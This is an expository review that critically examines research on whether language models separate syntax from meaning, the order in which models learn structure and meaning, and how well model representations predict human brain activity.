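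| Model | Centroid subtracted | Correct template | Own paraphrase in closest three |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | None | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| | Semantic | 0.85 | 0.66 |
| | Syntactic | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Qwen2-7b | None | 0.82 | 0.91 |
| | Semantic | 0.82 | 0.66 |
| | Syntactic | 0.01 | 0.92 |
| Gemma3-12b | None | 0.86 | 0.55 |
| | Semantic | 0.86 | 0.42 |
| | Syntactic | 0.01 | 0.64 |

This looks like a double dissociation, and it appeared in all three models. In DeepSeek-V3, the centroids of unrelated sentences lowered template accuracy only to 0.81 and paraphrase accuracy only to 0.83.

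The fall in template accuracy is weaker evidence than it looks. The researchers had to know each sentence's template to choose which direction to subtract, and they trained the classifier on unaltered vectors. The classifier presumably identified a template largely by the direction its sentences share, so subtracting that direction was almost certain to make it fail. A new classifier trained on the altered vectors might still have identified the template.

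The semantic subtraction has the opposite weakness, because it left much of the meaning in place. In DeepSeek-V3, two thirds of the sentences could still be matched with their paraphrases afterwards. The survival of structure is therefore weaker evidence that syntax and meaning are separable than it would be if all the meaning had been removed. The two centroids together account for at most about 40 per cent of a vector's squared length in the central layers, so most of the representation lies outside both.

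### Why the two measures of meaning disagree

On the neighbourhood measure, subtracting semantic centroids hardly changed the score for structure, but subtracting syntactic centroids clearly lowered the score for meaning, especially in the central layers. Acevedo and colleagues suggest that a sentence's grammatical structure doesn't depend on what its words mean, but its meaning depends partly on that structure, for example on which noun comes before the verb. They consider this compatible with the view that syntax is an autonomous part of language.

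Yet the same subtraction made it easier to find a sentence's paraphrase, as the table shows, probably because the paraphrases were written to have different structures from the originals. Similar structure is therefore a misleading clue in that test. Suppose the first number in a vector stands for structure and the other two for meaning. A sentence is (3, 2, 0), its paraphrase is (0, 2, 0), and an unrelated sentence with the same structure is (3, 0, 1). The researchers measured closeness by the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The original's cosine is 0.55 with its paraphrase and 0.79 with the unrelated sentence, so the unrelated sentence is closer. If we erase structure from the original, it becomes (0, 2, 0) and the cosines become 1 and 0, so the paraphrase is closer.

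The neighbourhood measure checks whether sentences that are close together have paraphrases that are close together, but it never compares a sentence with its own paraphrase. Subtracting syntactic centroids can disturb this match without destroying any meaning, because sentences with different templates lose different directions, which changes the distances between them. Some of the original match may also have come from grammar, since two sentences that both contain "must", for instance, probably have paraphrases that do too. The case for autonomous syntax therefore depends on which measure of meaning we trust, and the more direct one doesn't support the claim that erasing structure damages meaning.

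### Training a map to separate them

Averages are a crude way to find a direction. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, instead trained a map that rearranges a model's representation into three blocks, one for syntax, one for meaning and one for everything else. They compared three kinds of map:

- A permutation only reorders the units, so it can succeed only if some units carry syntax and others carry meaning.
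- An orthogonal map rotates the representation but keeps all lengths and angles, so it can separate directions that are at right angles, as in the example with *a* + *b* and *a* − *b*.
- An invertible linear map can also stretch and slant the representation, so it can separate directions that are not at right angles.

To see why the last kind might be necessary, suppose that unit 1 carries *a* + *b* and unit 2 carries only *b*. A change in *a* moves the activity along the first axis, while a change in *b* moves it diagonally. These directions are 45 degrees apart, so no rotation can put each on its own axis. But if we subtract unit 2 from unit 1 and keep unit 2 unchanged, we get *a* and *b*.

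The researchers trained the maps on 3,900 sentences, each with a paraphrase and a sentence of the same structure. Training brought a sentence close to its paraphrase in the meaning block and close to its structural match in the syntax block. They then tested the maps on 627 other sentences. In the test of syntax, each sentence had one structural match hidden among 70 paraphrases, and the syntax block should find the match more often than the meaning block does. The selectivity score is the difference between the two success rates divided by the syntax block's rate. If the syntax block succeeds 80 per cent of the time and the meaning block 20 per cent, the score is (80 − 20)/80 = 0.75. The test of meaning reverses the roles. These are the scores when only the closest sentence counted:

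| Model | Score | Permutation | Orthogonal | Invertible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | Syntax | 0.17 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| | Meaning | 0.04 | 0.56 | 0.80 |
| Pythia 410M | Syntax | 0.33 | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| | Meaning | 0.16 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| GPT-2 XL | Syntax | 0.00 | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| | Meaning | 0.00 | 0.48 | 0.79 |

The paper's main text attributes its central table to GPT-2 XL, but the caption names Pythia 410M. The fuller results in the appendix show that the caption is right. The mistake doesn't weaken the conclusion, because the contrast between permutations and the other maps is even greater in GPT-2 XL.

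GPT-2 XL was also one of the seven models in which Kryvosheieva and colleagues found units that respond consistently to particular grammatical errors. The two results are compatible because a unit can respond reliably to both a missing "s" and word meanings, in which case no reordering of units will separate syntax from meaning. The search may also have missed a better permutation, since the researchers had to train an approximate permutation and then convert it into a real one.

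We know less about what the blocks contain than about how well they separate. Saha and colleagues point out that paraphrases often share words, which makes them easier to match, but the study's structural matches can share words too. "Whales breathe through blowholes on their heads when surfacing" and "Dolphins navigate through echoes in their brains when hunting" both have "through", "their" and "when" in the same places. A block that detected only these grammatical words could match the two sentences without representing how either fits together. The researchers report that structural matches usually have few tokens in common at the same positions, which makes this explanation less likely for the data as a whole. A test using sentences with the same structure but different grammatical words would settle whether the block represents structure.

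### Whether the map finds the separation or creates it

A flexible enough map can make a network appear to have almost any organisation. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proved that, under fairly weak assumptions, a map of unlimited complexity can match any neural network with any algorithm. In one experiment, an algorithm for a language task perfectly matched a model with random weights, even though the model couldn't do the task. The problem doesn't arise if the map must be linear, and all the maps in the study by Saha and colleagues are linear.

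Researchers can still make mistakes with linear maps, particularly when they use a trained subspace to change what a model does. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes one such mistake. Suppose one direction varies with a noun's grammatical number but has no effect on the output, while another could affect the output but normally stays constant. A direction that combines the two appears to carry number, and changing the activity along it alters the model's answer. But the answer changes because the intervention pushes activity along the normally constant direction to an unusual value, and the model may never use the combined direction when it runs without intervention.

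Saha and colleagues ran several controls to check that their method doesn't create the separations it finds. They also applied it to image models, where it separated an image's content from its artistic style. When they shuffled the content and style labels before training, the selectivity scores fell to about zero. The method also failed, as it should, to separate the identity of a handwritten-digit image from the digit it shows, because anything that identifies the image also reveals the digit.

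These are good controls, but the researchers ran none of them on language models. The maps worked on new sentences, so they captured something general about the representations. A map that had only memorised its training sentences would have failed. This result doesn't show that the separation arose from learning language, though. Even a model with random weights gives similar vectors to sentences that share words, so the same experiment on an untrained model would show how much of the score comes from the words alone.

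The paper's abstract reports that syntax and meaning dissociate under ablation, but the language experiments only compare which sentences each block retrieves, so they don't show whether the model uses the subspaces. The researchers erased subspaces from a running network only in small recurrent networks, which process their input step by step. They trained one group of these to report either the motion or the colour of a display. An intact network was right 87 per cent of the time on both tasks. Erasing the motion subspace reduced accuracy to 51 per cent on motion and 84 per cent on colour, while erasing the colour subspace reduced it to 56 per cent on colour and 85 per cent on motion. This is a double dissociation, which neither single units nor rotations had revealed.

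In the same networks, the researchers used a simpler method to find one direction that predicted the motion signal well and another that predicted the colour signal well. These directions contained the information, but erasing either one changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point, so the networks did not depend on them. Syntax and meaning can be retrieved from blocks in the language models, but the models might not depend on those blocks either, and only an experiment on the models' behaviour can rule that out.

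### Comparing the blocks with the brain

Brain imaging studies have not found voxels that respond to syntax alone, but Saha and colleagues leave open whether the brain separates syntax from meaning in some other way. They compared the models with the brain by using each block to predict brain activity in five people who had read the 627 test sentences in a scanner. The meaning block predicted activity in the language network better than the syntax block did, and the original representation predicted it better than either.

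The researchers take this as consistent with a language network that responds more to meaning than to form. The result doesn't show that the brain has two corresponding subspaces, because a single mixed system could also resemble one block more than the other. Some of the meaning block's advantage may also come from what the sentences are about. When the researchers generated pictures from the sentences, an image model's representations of the pictures' content predicted the language network's activity almost as well as the original sentence representations did. Pictures contain no grammar or words, so much of the activity these models predict may reflect general knowledge of the things a sentence describes.

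### Answers that follow a sentence's template

A model that represents structure separately from meaning could respond to the structure and ignore the meaning. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that answered "France" both to "Where is Paris located?" and to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", a nonsensical question with a similar sequence of parts of speech.

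To study such errors, they further trained OLMo-2 models of three sizes on 21,606 examples of facts. Each type of fact, such as a place's country or a person's occupation, had its own template. The wording was deliberately vague, as in "is generally understood to have a fundamental association with", so it gave little indication of the type of fact. The researchers then changed the words or used the template of a different type of fact. The table gives the range of accuracy across the three sizes for the instruction-following versions of the models.

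| Wording of the prompt | Usual template for the fact | Template from another type of fact |
|---|---|---|
| Same as in training | 0.92–0.94 | 0.40–0.51 |
| Synonyms | 0.91–0.93 | 0.40–0.43 |
| Antonyms | 0.90–0.93 | 0.41–0.56 |
| Random words with the same parts of speech | 0.13–0.24 | 0.24–0.27 |
| Paraphrase with a different structure | 0.53–0.84 | 0.44–0.63 |

The nonsense question about Paris is therefore not typical. When the words made no sense, the models usually failed to give the expected answer, even though the template was familiar.

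Shaib and colleagues' main evidence that syntax can override meaning is that models answered as if nothing had changed when antonyms replaced words in the prompt. But some of the antonyms cancel each other out. For example, "have a fundamental association with" became "lack a superficial detachment with", which roughly means having an association, so the model's answer may have been reasonable.

The drop with unfamiliar templates is also hard to interpret, because the vague wording often allowed several answers. In one prompt, the United Kingdom "is generally understood to have a fundamental association with" something. The model answered "England", which the researchers marked wrong because they expected "London". During training, the template had been the best clue to the expected answer. The experiment shows that models learn to use the template when the wording is vague, but not that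 they ignore clear wording.

The researchers also tested models without giving them this extra training. They asked the models to judge whether a short post was positive, negative or neutral, and replaced words in the instructions with synonyms. OLMo-2-7B was right 85 per cent of the time with templates they considered familiar and 48 per cent with others. For GPT-4o, the figures were 69 and 36 per cent. But they had classified a template as familiar for a given post if the model answered correctly with the original wording. A model that answers incorrectly with the original wording, for any reason, will probably still do so after a few words are replaced with synonyms, so some of the gap would appear even if syntax had no effect. Shaib and colleagues call the GPT-4o results speculative because they don't know whether OpenAI trained the model on these templates. They also did not test models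 that reason before answering.

Some individual errors are harder to dismiss. Asked "What is not the attitude of this bulletin?" about a cheerful post, GPT-4o-mini answered that the attitude was positive, as if the "not" were absent. It may have been following the question's template, or just familiar words such as "attitude". Researchers could test this by subtracting the template's direction from the model's representations while it answers and checking whether the answer then reflects the "not". Acevedo and colleagues suggest using their centroids to steer models in such cases, but so far they have altered only the representations they analysed, not the text a model produces.

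## The order in which language models learn structure and meaning

The experiments on layers and subspaces used models that had finished training. To study how a model develops, researchers test checkpoints, copies saved during training, much as they would test children at different ages. A checkpoint's age is the number of tokens the model has trained on. Some checkpoint studies conclude that models learn structure before meaning, but at least one concludes the opposite.

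### A direct comparison with children

Evanson, Lakretz and King (2023), in *Language acquisition*, trained 48 small GPT-2 models on Wikipedia text, each from a different random starting point. Every 100 training steps, they gave each model 96 tests with pairs of correct and incorrect sentences, as in BLiMP. By the end of training, all 48 models did better than chance on 64 of the tests.

The models learned in much the same order. The researchers ranked the 64 tests by how long a model took to reach 90 per cent of its final accuracy, and the correlation between two models' rankings averaged 0.74. But the models were learning most of the skills at the same time. Accuracy on 95 per cent of the tests was already rising within the first 300 steps, at different rates, so a skill that seems to come late may have started early and improved slowly.

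The data on children came from Friedmann and colleagues, who recorded 54 Hebrew speakers aged between 18 months and almost six years talking at home and grouped the structures the children used into three stages. Evanson and colleagues took one structure from each stage: simple sentences, questions with words like "what", and relative clauses, as in "the boy that I saw". They tested whether the models could make verbs agree with their subjects in these three kinds of sentence. Of the 48 models, 46 learned the three structures in the same order as the children.

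The paper puts the probability of this happening by chance at (1/6)⁴⁶, because three items can come in six orders. That calculation treats the models as independent, but the study found that they share an order. This leaves only one order to compare with the children's, and it would match by chance one time in six.

The match is also doubtful for the third stage. In "The cat of the lady is hungry", a model can get the verb right by matching it to the nearest noun, but this shortcut fails in "The cat of the ladies is hungry", where the nearest noun is plural. When the two nouns differed in number, the models did no better than chance on relative clauses, so they had not learned the structure. A larger GPT-2 trained on over 200 times as much text scored above 75 per cent on these cases. Since all three stages concern syntax, the comparison can't show whether children or models learn syntax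 before meaning.

### A sudden change in attention

In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) examined BERT's internal workings as it learned grammar. In a trained BERT, some attention heads specialise in grammatical relations. When the model processes "nests" in "builds ugly nests", one head may draw mainly on "ugly" and another on "builds". The researchers used the attention weights to draw links between words and counted how many were grammatically correct. In all three training runs, this count jumped within a brief window, as the model's prediction error fell steeply. Accuracy on the BLiMP grammar tests jumped soon afterwards.

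Such jumps can be an artefact of scoring. A BLiMP pair counts as correct only if the model assigns the grammatical sentence a higher probability than the ungrammatical one. Accuracy can therefore jump even when the probability of the grammatical sentence rises steadily, if many pairs cross that threshold at about the same time. Chen and colleagues checked this with continuous measures and still found the jumps.

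They then interfered with the training. They added a term to the training error that either penalised or rewarded attention between grammatically related words. These were the results after 100,000 steps:

| Attention to related words | Prediction error | Grammar (BLiMP) | General language tasks (GLUE) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Rewarded throughout | 2.39 | 0.74 | 0.59 |
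| Penalised throughout | 2.02 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Penalised for the first 3,000 steps only | 1.75 | 0.75 | 0.74 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that this kind of attention is necessary for grammatical ability. Their evidence is stronger than they would get from damaging a finished model, because a model trained under the penalty from the start could have learned another way to do the task. But "necessary" is too strong, since the penalised model still scored 67 per cent, where chance is 50. It also did worse on general language tasks. A word's grammatical partners are often good clues to its meaning, so a model that can't attend to "builds" and "ugly" will be worse at predicting "nests", for reasons that have little to do with grammar.

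The brief penalty seems to have helped slightly, perhaps by letting the model develop another useful strategy first, but the benefit faded with longer training. When the researchers kept the penalty on for much longer before removing it, syntactic attention never jumped. They liken this to a critical learning period, after which a learner can no longer acquire a particular ability.

### Studies in which structure came first

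Chen and colleagues compared two signs of grammatical learning, one inside the model and one in its behaviour. Three studies from 2026 compared structure with meaning, and in all three the models learned structure first.

*Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs* also applied its centroids, the averages of the vectors for sentences that share a structure or a meaning, to checkpoints of Pythia-6.9b, one of a family of models with public checkpoints. Very early in training, the syntactic centroids accounted for up to about half of a sentence vector's squared length in the layer where their share was largest. The semantic share built up later. The syntactic share surged at step 512, about 1 billion tokens into a run of 300 billion, and its distribution over the layers at that point differed from that in the finished model. The researchers leave the reason to future work.

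Two features of the method favour this order. First, the semantic centroids come from translations into other languages, but Pythia's training text was meant to be entirely English. A checkpoint that had learned what English words mean, but not yet the small amount of Turkish or Arabic in its training data, would seem to represent little meaning. Second, the researchers removed from each semantic centroid whatever it shared with the syntactic one, so any overlap counted as syntax.

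*Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (Shirin Abkenar, Fu and colleagues, 2026) compared the probabilities that Pythia models gave to correct and incorrect word forms, as in "I love books" and "I love book". The models began to favour the correct forms by about 100 million tokens of training, and their scores levelled off between 1 billion and 10 billion. To track meaning, the researchers measured how similar a word's vector at each checkpoint was to its vector at the end of training. The vectors began to approach their final directions only well after 1 billion tokens, and settled after 100 billion.

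However, a model's vectors can change direction without losing any information about meaning. Suppose "cat" is (1, 0) and "dog" is (0.8, 0.6), and further training rotates both by 90 degrees, to (0, 1) and (−0.6, 0.8). The cosine between "cat" and "dog" is 0.8 before and after, so the model represents them as equally similar. Yet the cosine between each word's old and new vectors is 0, which on this measure would mean that the model had not begun to learn either word before the rotation.

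The settling point may also depend on how long training lasts. It came about a third of the way through training for both Pythia (roughly 100 billion of 300 billion tokens) and a newer model, OLMo 3 (about 2 trillion of 5.9 trillion). OLMo 3 seems unlikely to need 20 times as much text to learn what words mean. But its word-form scores also levelled off later than Pythia's, so other differences between the models may play a part.

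The third study is better controlled. In *Language Models Learn Constructional Semantics, Not To Mention Syntax*, Scivetti, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) tested the form and meaning of the same expressions, such as "let alone" and "much less", so a difference in frequency can't explain why the model learned one before the other. To test form, they used ungrammatical sentences such as "I couldn't lift a tiny rock, let alone I couldn't lift a huge one". To test meaning, they gave the model "I couldn't lift a tiny rock, let alone a huge one" and compared the probabilities of two follow-up sentences, one saying that the tiny rock is easier to lift than the huge one and the other saying that it is harder.

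A model could get this right from general knowledge about rocks alone, so the researchers measured how much more strongly it favoured the right follow-up after "let alone" than after "or", which implies no such comparison. They also swapped the rocks, so that "let alone" implied something contrary to common sense. The models learned the form of "let alone" early, at about the time their BLiMP scores levelled off. They learned its meaning much later, along with general knowledge of the world.

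None of the models trained on a human-scale amount of text did better than chance on meaning. "Let alone" would occur about 860 times in 100 million words at the rate Scivetti and colleagues found in a large collection of American English, so it isn't extremely rare. But the meaning test is harder than the form test, because a model has to infer a scale of difficulty and apply it to a new sentence. It can pass the form test by learning what kinds of phrase follow "let alone".

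### A study in which meaning came first

In *Is Child-Directed Language Optimized for Word Learning?*, Padovani, Jumelet and colleagues (2026) found the opposite order. They trained GPT-2 models for 20 passes over 10 million tokens from one of four sources: speech to children, conversation between adults, general written English and Wikipedia. To test verb meaning, they compared "You can sit out here by me on the other stool" with the same sentence containing "try" instead of "sit". To test syntax, they compared "The painter in front of the waiter enjoys" with "The painters in front of the waiter enjoys".

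With all four sources, the models improved on verbs before agreement. After one pass through the speech to children, they scored almost 80 per cent on verbs and under 60 per cent on agreement. With written text, agreement scores began to catch up after about the third pass.

The choice of tests can explain much of the disagreement between these studies. A model can often choose "sit" over "try" because "sit" and "stool" tend to occur together, but to choose "painter" over "painters" it has to ignore the noun next to the verb. Padovani and colleagues therefore paired a fairly easy test of meaning with a fairly hard test of syntax. Scivetti and colleagues did the reverse. "I love books" is an easier test of grammar than the sentence about the painter, and "sit" and "stool" make an easier test of meaning than "let alone". A fair comparison would need syntactic and semantic tests of equal difficulty,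 and there is no agreed way to match them.

Padovani and colleagues also tested whether learning verbs depends on syntax. When they shuffled the words within each training sentence, accuracy on verbs fell from 92.9 per cent to about 80 for models trained on speech to children. Accuracy fell less when they kept the word order but replaced the words around the verb with others of the same grammatical type. They found the same pattern with all four sources and concluded that syntax matters more than co-occurring words for learning verbs. The comparison is uneven, because the replacements changed only about 10 per cent of the words in the speech to children, while shuffling disrupted whole sentences. Still, word order clearly helped, although the models learned a good deal about verbs without it. This suggests that learning meaning can depend partly on structure, even when meaning seems to come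 first.

### How much depends on frequency

Language models get more training on common patterns. Evanson and colleagues note that simple sentences are more frequent than nested ones and also need fewer steps to put together, so their results can't show whether frequency or complexity determined the order of learning. Frequency could also lead models to learn syntax before meaning in general. A rule such as verb agreement helps a model predict words in a large share of sentences, while the meaning of "stool" helps only where stools come up. A model trained to reduce its average error would then learn common grammatical patterns early, even if nothing in its design put syntax first.

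The four sources of text provide some evidence on this, because the learner was the same each time. Meaning had its longest lead over structure with speech to children and its shortest with written text, so the order of learning depends partly on what the learner reads or hears. To isolate the effect of frequency, researchers could make a rare structure common in the training text and see whether models learn it earlier in the order.

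### What children hear and do

Speech to children is simple and repetitive. In the collection that Padovani and colleagues used, the average sentence had 4.55 words, compared with about 20 in Wikipedia, and the ratio of distinct words to total words was about a fifth of Wikipedia's. Short sentences contain few of the long-distance relations that the agreement test requires, which may be why agreement lagged furthest behind in the models trained on this speech.

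Children recognise some frequent words in their first year. According to the work that Evanson and colleagues review, they produce questions at about 30 months and nested sentences at about 42. The apparent order, words first and syntax later, depends on the measure for children too. Experiments that measure how long babies look or how fast they suck have shown that babies who don't yet speak can tell grammatical words from content words, so they are sensitive to some clues to structure long before they can put a sentence together.

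Children also seem to use sentence structure to learn word meanings, and vice versa. It is hard to learn a verb just by watching the scene it describes, since "chase" and "flee" can describe the same scene. According to the theory of syntactic bootstrapping, children narrow down a verb's meaning using the sentence structures in which they hear it. In experiments that support the theory, learners identified verbs more easily from such structures than from scenes alone. But a child needs to know a few nouns to use a sentence like "The dog is chasing the cat", so children probably have to learn some word meanings first.

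Models and children also learn from very different amounts of language. A ten-year-old may have heard up to 100 million words, and has used nested sentences for years. After 100 million tokens, the Pythia models were only beginning to favour "books" over "book". Models can learn more from less text if they train on it repeatedly, as Padovani and colleagues' models did, but no child hears the same 10 million words 20 times. A model and a child that learn things in the same order may therefore do so for different reasons.

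### Similarity to the brain during training

Researchers have also used checkpoints to find out when a model's representations become useful for predicting human brain activity. In *From Language to Cognition*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) compared eight Pythia models at 34 checkpoints with five sets of brain recordings, mostly from the language network. Untrained models already scored about half as well as trained ones at predicting the recordings, apparently because even attention with random weights combines information from several words. Scores stayed at that level until about 128 million training tokens, rose steeply to a peak at around 8 billion, and then levelled off or declined slightly.

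Scores on grammar tests levelled off after around 4 billion tokens of training, while scores on tests of world knowledge and reasoning kept rising. The models' similarity to the brain followed the grammar scores significantly more closely than the other scores (p < 0.002). AlKhamissi and colleagues conclude that the brain's language network mainly encodes the structure of language and how its parts combine. But their other tests covered science questions and reasoning about social and physical situations, and none separately tested what ordinary words mean. If the models learned most word meanings between 128 million and 8 billion tokens, scores on such a test would match the brain data as well as the grammar scores do.

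Bonnasse-Gahot and Pallier (2026), in *Left-right asymmetry in predicting brain activity from LLMs' representations*, used OLMo-2 to predict the brain activity of 49 English speakers listening to *The Little Prince*. The predictions became better for the left hemisphere than for the right at around 10 billion training tokens, just as the model began to pass grammar tests and write well-formed sentences. Its progress in arithmetic, matching brackets and general knowledge followed different schedules.

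This study has a useful check on whether the two curves rise together by coincidence. OLMo-2 trained mostly on English and learned French and Chinese grammar later. When the researchers repeated the experiment with French and Chinese listeners, the gap between the hemispheres also appeared later. The model presumably learned French and Chinese words late too, so the check doesn't separate grammar from word meaning. Bonnasse-Gahot and Pallier warn against concluding that only syntax links the model to the brain.

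*Triple Phase Transitions* (Nakagi, Tada and colleagues, 2025) reports a less steady course. Six people watched 8.3 hours of films and television dramas in a scanner, and the researchers predicted their brain activity from models given descriptions of the scenes. The models' similarity to the brain rose sharply between about 1 billion and 10 billion tokens of training, as they began to follow the instructions in multiple-choice tests. It then fell until about 300 billion tokens, while test scores stagnated. After that it rose slightly, as the models began to answer correctly.

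The Pythia models stopped training at about 300 billion tokens, so we can't tell whether their similarity to the brain would have risen again later. The fall that Nakagi and colleagues found is harder to reconcile with the Pythia results, but the two studies measured different things. Nakagi and colleagues averaged over the whole brain, including areas that process what people see. They also focused on one late layer of each model, partly because it changed most between checkpoints. This choice probably made the transitions look sharper. Even during the fall, predictions kept improving for some parts of the temporal lobe.

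## What language models predict about brain activity

The studies that tracked a model's similarity to the brain during training all used an encoding model, a regression that predicts brain activity from features of the language a person hears or reads. When the features come from a language model, researchers can test which parts of its representation help predict activity in which brain area, and how long after a word. They can then compare brain areas with model parts, and processing time with layer depth, using ordinary stories instead of Jabberwocky or ungrammatical sentences. However, a prediction can succeed for reasons that have little to do with language.

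### From a story to a score

Suppose a person listens to a story in a scanner. The researchers give the transcript to a language model and save each word's vector at one layer. The scanner takes an image about every two seconds, in which time the listener hears several words, so the researchers combine the vectors of neighbouring words. They also shift or spread the vectors in time, because the blood-oxygen response lags behind the neural activity. For each image, they then have a list of numbers from the model and a measured activity, *y*, in each voxel.

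The regression gives each number a weight, *w*, so that the weighted sum, *ŷ*, comes close to *y*. There are often more weights than measurements. GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2, has 1,600 numbers per vector, while the two experiments in one widely used data set have 384 and 243 measurements. With that many weights, a regression can fit pure noise. Most researchers therefore use ridge regression, which minimises

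Σ (*y* − *ŷ*)² + λ Σ *w*²

The second term penalises large weights, and a larger λ makes the penalty stronger. The researchers then use the weights to predict brain activity for a part of the story left out of the regression, and correlate the prediction with the measured activity. A correlation of 0.3 means that the prediction accounts for 9 per cent of the variation (0.3²).

Even a perfect model of the brain would not reach a correlation of 1, because part of the measured activity is noise. Researchers can estimate the highest possible correlation, called the noise ceiling, by playing the same sentence several times. If half the variation in a voxel's response repeats and half is noise, a perfect prediction of the repeatable half would have a correlation of √0.5, or about 0.71, with the measured response. A language model with a correlation of 0.35 would reach about half that ceiling.

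A high score doesn't show that the model and the brain do the same thing. *Computational Language Modeling and the Promise of In Silico Experimentation* warns against inferring that the brain predicts upcoming words just because a model trained to predict them also predicts brain activity. A model that closely resembled the brain should predict its activity, but a model could also do so without that resemblance. *Back to the Feature* (2026) adds that a single score doesn't show which dimensions of the representation produced it.

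### Predictions that succeed without any language

The most cited study of this kind, by Schrimpf and colleagues in 2021, compared 43 models on three sets of brain recordings. GPT-2 XL did best, and on one set it appeared to explain all the variation that was not noise. Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues reanalysed the same recordings in *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains* (2026) and found that much of this success came from how Schrimpf's team had divided the data.

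Schrimpf and colleagues assigned sentences to the training and test sets at random, so sentences from one passage could end up in both. Brain activity drifts slowly, partly for reasons unrelated to the text. If the responses to four successive sentences are 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3, and only the third is in the test set, a regression can predict about 1.2 from the neighbouring responses without using the sentence's meaning. It only needs features that are similar for neighbouring sentences, as a language model's features usually are.

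To measure the effect, Hadidi and colleagues built a set of features that contained no language and recorded only which passage or story a stimulus came from and which stimuli were close together in time. With the random division, these features predicted brain activity at least as well as GPT-2 XL on all three sets of recordings. They accounted for over 80 per cent of what GPT-2 XL explained in one set, over 50 per cent in another and nearly all of it in the third. When the researchers kept whole passages or stories out of the training data, these features predicted nothing. GPT-2 XL's scores fell, but it still predicted some activity.

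The way the researchers divided the data also changed which layers seemed to match the brain best. In the dataset of short passages, the early and late layers of GPT-2 XL did best with the random division, and the middle layers did best with the stricter one. The layers' scores under the two divisions had a correlation of −0.60 to −0.86, depending on how the researchers combined the tokens. Correcting the error in the random division can therefore reverse a conclusion about which layers match the brain.

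Hadidi and colleagues also found that the position of a word or sentence and the rate of words predicted these recordings about as well as trained models did. These simple features fully accounted for the success of untrained models. This is another possible explanation for some of the similarity that AlKhamissi and colleagues found between untrained models and the brain.

Samuel Nastase, a neuroscientist who works with encoding models, agrees with the methodological criticism in *Open reviews* (2025) but warns against applying it to the whole field. The reanalysed recordings came from only ten, five and five people, and some of the material was unlike normal reading or listening. Many other studies tested their predictions on continuous stretches of text held out of training. One result that failed in the reanalysis was that models better at predicting the next word also predict brain activity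 better, but Nastase points out that Caucheteux and King found this relationship in about 100 people with functional MRI and 95 with MEG.

Jia (2026), in *Do Language Models Align with Brains?*, applied stricter controls, and none of the tested models' representations passed them. However, *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language* found that the correlations remain when researchers reduce the number of features, and that they depend on training with human language. If position and word rate fully explained the correlations, the type of training should matter much less. It therefore makes sense to check each study for these confounds instead of accepting or rejecting all the studies.

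### Averaging away the meaning

Caucheteux, Gramfort and King (2021), in *Disentangling Syntax and Semantics in the Brain with Deep Networks*, used recordings of 345 people listening to 27 stories to look for brain areas that correspond to the syntactic part of a model's representation. For every sentence in the stories, they generated ten others with the same structure but different words, and averaged GPT-2's vectors for them. Acevedo and colleagues later used the same idea in their syntactic centroids to erase structure. As a check, Caucheteux and colleagues trained linear models on the averages, and these could recover parts of speech and the depth of the sentence's structure, but not the semantic categories of the words.

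The researchers took the score with the averages as the contribution of syntax. They subtracted it from the score with GPT-2's ordinary vectors and took the difference as the contribution of meaning. They also compared layer 9 with the model's initial word vectors, which don't depend on context, to separate combined structure and meaning from the properties of single words.

Combined structure helped predict activity across temporal and inferior frontal areas on both sides of the brain. Combined meaning also made a widespread contribution, which peaked in the cingulate, supramarginal and middle frontal cortex and lay partly outside the language network. Caucheteux and colleagues concluded that syntax and meaning share a distributed system rather than having separate modules.

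The study controls for the known confounds fairly well. It tested predictions on continuous stretches of data and counted only improvements over what the rate and sounds of the words could predict. Random sentences of the same length as the originals predicted brain activity less well, so sentence length alone doesn't explain the effect of structure.

The conclusion about modules is less certain. The researchers averaged the brain activity of everyone who heard a story, which blurs neighbouring areas. They also defined meaning as whatever remained after removing syntax, so they acknowledge that it included emotional tone and writing style. The results are evidence against the view that only one area carries information about syntax, but syntax and meaning could both be widespread and still be strongest in different areas.

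### Training models on syntax or meaning alone

Pasquiou, Lakretz and colleagues (2023), in *Information-Restricted Neural Language Models Reveal Different Brain Regions' Sensitivity*, looked for such differences by removing information from the text before training. They prepared three versions of a collection of English novels. The first was the full text, the second kept only the content words, and the third replaced all words and punctuation marks with labels giving the part of speech, grammatical features such as number and tense, and how many phrases ended there. On each version, they trained a small GPT-2 and GloVe, an older method that gives every word the same vector in every context. They then used the models to predict the brain activity of 51 people listening to *The Little Prince*.

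The syntax models and the meaning models each predicted activity across the language network and beyond. To compare where each type did best, the researchers took the 10 per cent of voxels with the highest scores for each and divided the number of voxels in both sets by the number in at least one set. With GPT-2, this overlap was 0.20 in the left hemisphere and 0.60 in the right. If the two sets are equal in size, they share a third of their voxels in the left hemisphere and three quarters in the right.

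In the left hemisphere, the syntax models predicted activity best along the superior temporal lobe, in the temporal pole and in parts of the inferior frontal gyrus. The meaning models predicted it best in the posterior middle temporal gyrus, the angular gyrus and the groove above the inferior frontal gyrus. Adding the meaning model to the syntax model improved predictions almost everywhere, while adding the syntax model to the meaning model improved them only in a few areas, mainly the superior temporal gyrus, the temporal pole and the inferior frontal gyrus.

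This is evidence for differences of degree within a shared system, and it fits none of the anatomical accounts exactly. Matchin and Hickok expect the posterior middle temporal gyrus to be central to syntax, but here its activity matched the meaning models better than the syntax models. The upper part of area 44, which Friederici associates with syntax, was among the few left-hemisphere areas where the best voxels for syntax and meaning overlapped.

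The models also did not separate syntax and meaning perfectly. A classifier could identify a word's grammatical labels from the meaning models with 45 per cent accuracy, when chance was 16 per cent, because content words usually reveal their part of speech. Some of the apparent effect of meaning may therefore be grammatical. The superior temporal result may partly reflect the sound of the narrator's voice, because this area lies close to the auditory cortex and the syntax models had access to punctuation and the ends of phrases, where a narrator tends to pause or change pitch. Pasquiou and colleagues adjusted for loudness, word rate and word frequency, but not for pitch or position in the sentence.

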